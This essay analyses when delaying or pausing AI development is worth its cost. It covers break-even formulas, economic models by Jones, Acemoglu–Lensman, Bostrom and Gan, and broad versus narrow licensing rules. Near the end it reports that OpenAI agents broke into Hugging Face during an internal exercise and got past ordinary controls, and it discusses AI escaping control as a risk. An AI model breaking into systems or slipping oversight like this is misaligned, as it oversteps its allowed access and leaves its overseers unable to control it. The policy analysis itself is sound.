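Let a future in which AI goes well be worth 1 and a catastrophe be worth 0. Without a delay, the chance of catastrophe is p. A delay lowers that chance by d but loses a share c of the benefits. Going ahead is then worth 1 − p on average, and waiting is worth (1 − c)(1 − p + d), so waiting is better when

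d > c(1 − p)/(1 − c)

If a year's delay loses 1% of the benefits at stake and the risk of catastrophe, p, is 10%, the delay breaks even when it cuts that risk by 0.9 of a percentage point. When the risk is fairly small, each 1% of the benefits lost must reduce the risk by roughly one point. If p is 50%, half a point is enough, because there is a 50% chance that a catastrophe would have eliminated the benefits anyway.

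The size of c depends on whose future counts and on the discount rate, which is the percentage of its value a benefit loses for each year people wait for it. If AI's benefits would come as a steady stream lasting forever, a year's delay would reduce their total value by about the discount rate. For people alive today, the main harm from delay is dying before the benefits arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. That is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. The last column below assumes a starting risk of 10%.

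| Who counts | Share lost in a year's delay | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today, if AI would end most deaths | 0.75% | 0.7 points |
| All generations, discounted at 3% a year | 3% | 2.7 points |
| All generations, discounted at 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 0.09 points |
| All generations for a million years, undiscounted | 0.0001% | 0.00009 points |

Someone who gives future generations full weight should accept long delays for tiny gains in safety, as Nick Bostrom argued in 2003. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the gain must be much larger to justify the same delay. Expecting extinction can also make people discount the future more, since it makes sense to consume early if the world may end soon. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that acknowledging the danger can therefore weaken the incentive to prevent it.

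*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept higher risks. If so, an AI company's chief executive could sincerely not want to die and still launch AGI too early for everyone else.

### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use. Under these assumptions, using AI is worth the risk until a year of life is worth ten times a person's annual consumption (10% divided by 1%). In the United States, a year of life is now worth about $250,000, roughly six times annual consumption of $40,000 per person, so continuing would still be worthwhile.

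That figure rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption declines. If every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, society should run the AI for 40 years. People would end up 55 times richer if they survived, but the chance of extinction over that time would be one in three. If each doubling adds only half as much satisfaction as the last, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%. And if the danger is 2% a year instead of 1%, it shouldn't start in either case.

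In a second version of the model, society faces the whole risk once, on the day it adopts AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking for different values of the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which are the column headings. The coefficient is close to 1 when each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, and 2 when each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| What successful AI brings | 1.01 | 2 | 3 |
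|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

In the last two columns, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because consumption can bring only so much satisfaction. Medical advances justify much more risk than extra consumption does, because longer lives directly offset a risk of death. Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and a coefficient of 2, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too.

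Jones leaves out the main reason for a slowdown, which is that waiting might make AI safer. He says it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further and only then make his calculation. His cutoffs therefore indicate when a delay should end. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses, and corrected an error in the code in 2025. In the corrected version, some pause is worthwhile for certain parameter values.

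### Waiting to learn

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give a different reason for delay. In their model, people learn over time whether the technology is dangerous, though nobody makes it safer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is disastrously harmful, and that if it is, the harm comes to light at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without such a discovery, the chance falls to about 8%. Industries that adopt AI early may be unable to give it up if it proves dangerous, so the best course is to adopt it in a few low-risk industries first and in more as confidence grows.

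"Regulating Transformative Technologies", by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, finds that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. When the benefits are growing quickly, most of them lie in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of the total.

This result depends on the assumptions that some harm is irreversible and that people learn about the danger at the same rate however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the second assumption for simplicity, and it is close to the opposite of Belrose's view that researchers learn by building things and watching them fail. If she is right, researchers would learn much less in years without new models. The model is also about how businesses use AI, so it supports restrictions on risky uses more directly than limits on training.

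Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both ways of learning. They favour a cap on how much a developer may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. For example, Larch might be allowed to train a model three times as large as its last one this year, and ten times as large next year if nothing alarming turns up. They prove that such a limit gives the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know what the developer has privately learned or how little it cares about harm to others. Of the policies with this guarantee, it is also the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon halfway through. The proof makes the strong assumption that the regulator wants what is best for society.

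### Time spent in danger

Going slowly could also increase the risk. Suppose the world must pass through a stage of technology that carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 18% if the stage lasts 20 years, but a little under 10% if it lasts ten. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) add that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety, so risk may rise and then fall as technology advances. Faster growth would then bring the safer period forward. In a December 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

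The argument works for state risk, the danger of living with a technology, but not for transition risk, the danger of inventing the next one. If each new generation of AI has a 2% chance of escaping control when developers first build it, ten generations carry the same total risk whether they take five years or 50. Speed then matters only if it changes the 2% chance, as safety advocates think it does.

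Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their basic result applies to speeding up all technology equally, so it has little bearing on slowing frontier AI while vaccines and pandemic detection advance as before. A critic in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion of the argument, suspected that the argument fails if the risk from AI peaks high enough, and noted that society could spend more on safety without slowing growth. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that a safe superintelligence could reduce other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so delaying it tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined.

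### Bostrom's case for a late, short pause

Bostrom counts only people alive today and leaves future generations to possible later work. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. If people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. This cutoff depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

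When Bostrom assumes that the risk falls over time, instead of comparing only now with never, waiting is often better. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50% and eight months for 20%. At 5%, there is no reason to wait.

Discounting future years of life can favor delaying superintelligence, although it usually makes people impatient. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year. Without discounting, it is best to launch immediately. With a 3% annual discount rate, it is best to wait 29 years, because discounting shrinks the centuries people might gain much more than the decades they might lose. But if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, launching immediately is best again.

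The short waits depend partly on an unrealistic death rate. Bostrom gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, so a life expectancy of 40 years means that 2.5% of people die annually. The true figure is 0.75%, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. In his model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after superintelligence and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. With the true death rate, the eight-month wait becomes about 11 years, or somewhat less after allowing for the population's aging.

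Bostrom's advice to hurry towards superintelligence and pause just before deploying it also depends on his assumption that safety research will be fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He expects the risk to fall at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next year. If superintelligence is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, the ideal would be to have the system today and test it for 1.3 years. The Sanders–Casar pause would start immediately instead of just before deployment. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

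Olle Häggström had already criticised Amodei's proposals as too weak. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the position he thinks Bostrom argues for "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom expects older people to prefer an earlier launch because they have less time to wait, but Häggström, who is 58, worries about AI killing him before he turns 65.

### What a month's pause buys

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, includes the danger a powerful model poses during a pause, which Bostrom's main calculations leave out. The value of a month's pause is mA − w, where m is the protection that a month of safety research adds, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger from another month with the current model.

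Gan considers an 18-month sprint from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. In the AI Futures Project's example, the chance of catastrophe during such a sprint is 75%. A 12-month pause at the start lowers it to 40% if safety research continues as usual, and to 15% if the chips freed from capabilities research are used for safety research. A pause helps less the later it starts, and after about 16 months an ordinary pause increases the risk, because the current model is already dangerous and a pause can prevent little further danger.

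Bostrom's preference for a late pause makes more sense if safety research becomes more productive as models improve and if old results go out of date. When Gan assumes that productivity triples during the sprint and that half of what researchers learn at the start is obsolete by the end, the best pause begins after nine months. The risk is then 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start, a far smaller difference than pausing at all makes.

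The 75% starting risk is a judgement, and many people think it is much too high. If every danger in Gan's model shrinks in proportion until the starting risk is 10%, the ordinary 12-month pause still lowers it to about 4%. That six-point fall is more than enough to break even in every row of the earlier table. But the result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. If it were only a tenth as productive as the model assumes, the risk would fall by less than one point, too little to break even for anyone who discounts at 3%. If it achieved nothing, the pause would only increase the risk.

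Gan also estimates what customers would lose. One policy puts all of a company's chips into safety research for a year, then repeats the sprint with most of the chips still used for safety research. It leaves an 8% risk even if safety research is about 30% less productive than expected. Customers get no service until the sprint ends, and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Even if those five years were a tenth of everything at stake, the policy would give up 1.3% of the total and cut the risk by 67 percentage points.

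### One rule for everyone or only for the frontier?

Lawmakers have to specify whose work a law covers, but these models treat AI as a single thing that a government can slow. Suppose a broad rule requires a licence for every new AI system, and each review takes six months and costs $500,000 (both figures are invented). A narrow rule requires the same licence only for training runs above 10^26 operations.

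| | Cost of the broad rule | Cost of the narrow rule | Loss-of-control risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital imaging tool | Six-month delay and the fee | None | Practically none |
| University laboratory with a $1 million grant | Half the grant and a six-month wait | None | Practically none, and some safety research lost |
| Startup training a model with 10^25 operations | The fee and six months' running costs | None at present | Little now, more as methods improve |
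| Larch, with a run of 10^27 | Six-month delay | Six-month delay | Most of it, under either rule |

If the imaging tool would save 200 lives a year by finding strokes sooner, the broad rule would lead to 100 deaths without reducing the risk from superintelligence. The tool could still harm patients, but medical regulators already review such products, and hospitals can sue the maker. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that liability after the fact works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability is suited to harm from a faulty scanner, but it would not work for human extinction.

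In *Regulating AI*, the economist Jason Furman reports estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth. In a $30 trillion economy, losing one year of that growth would mean $30 billion to $300 billion less output in each later year. A broad rule puts all of this growth at risk, while a narrow one delays only the part that depends on new frontier models.

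The best argument for broad regulation is that, as methods improve, dangerous work will soon fall outside any narrow rule. If methods keep improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, then 27 months from now the startup's 10^25 operations will achieve what takes 10^26 today. New methods can also come from very small experiments. The Google researchers who introduced the Transformer in 2017 trained their largest version for three and a half days on eight chips, so a licence requirement for large runs would not have covered it.

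But a regulator can lower the threshold without covering everyone. An imaging tool trained with 10^20 operations would need more than 13 years of such progress to match a run of 10^26, and a model that learns only from scans won't learn to hack computers. Small experiments are harder to deal with, but if Gundlach's team is right, limiting large runs also reduces what developers can gain from small experiments.

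A broad rule might also attract more allies. Suppose the narrow rule would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and give up 0.3% of the benefits at stake, while the broad rule would cut the risk by 1.1 points and give up 0.8%. If losing 1% of the benefits is as bad as adding one point of risk, the narrow rule's net gain equals a 0.7-point cut in risk, and the broad rule's equals 0.3 points. Safety advocates should then prefer a broad bill only if it is more than 2.3 times as likely to become law.

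Broad limits on AI research seem unlikely to win over the coalition partners, who mostly want rules on how employers, police and chatbot companies use AI. Nurses and actors would gain little from making a university laboratory apply for a licence, and university laboratories, hospitals and startups would all have a new reason to lobby against the bill. Safety advocates could offer their partners separate rules on use and keep the limits on research narrow.

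Trammell and Aschenbrenner's warning applies most strongly to slowing everything, because that would also slow protection against other dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a rule treating all industries alike helps but generally isn't enough. If regulators can't tailor a tax to each industry, they can still do some good by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk is low.

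### If AI is a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise behind most of these calculations and compare AI with electricity and the internet. They accept that AI's abilities may improve quickly, but expect its effects to take decades, because businesses have to build useful products and then reorganise their work around them. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control through ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access, and they regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative.

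If this view is right, d is close to zero and a delay has almost no benefit. But c is also small, at least for a narrow rule, because businesses that need 20 years to make full use of the models they already have lose little by waiting an extra year for a better one. It is therefore a much stronger objection to broad rules, which would slow the spread of useful products, than to a short pause at the frontier.

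The events of 2026 count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face got past the kind of ordinary controls the argument relies on, at one of the companies best able to maintain them. The break-in happened during an internal exercise, so hospitals' and banks' slow adoption of AI offered no protection. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before also suggests that AI research can speed up without waiting for the rest of the economy. But people regained control of the agents, as they usually do after accidents with normal technologies, and METR measured progress on well-defined tasks, which are the easiest to automate. A year of fast progress in a few companies can't refute a forecast about how the whole economy will change over decades.

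Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that AI is a normal technology with no risk of catastrophe, and a 20% chance that it is dangerous. If it is dangerous, they put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and think a year's delay would halve it. The delay would then cut the overall risk from 2% to 1%. If it also meant losing 1% of what is at stake, the loss would almost exactly cancel the benefit.
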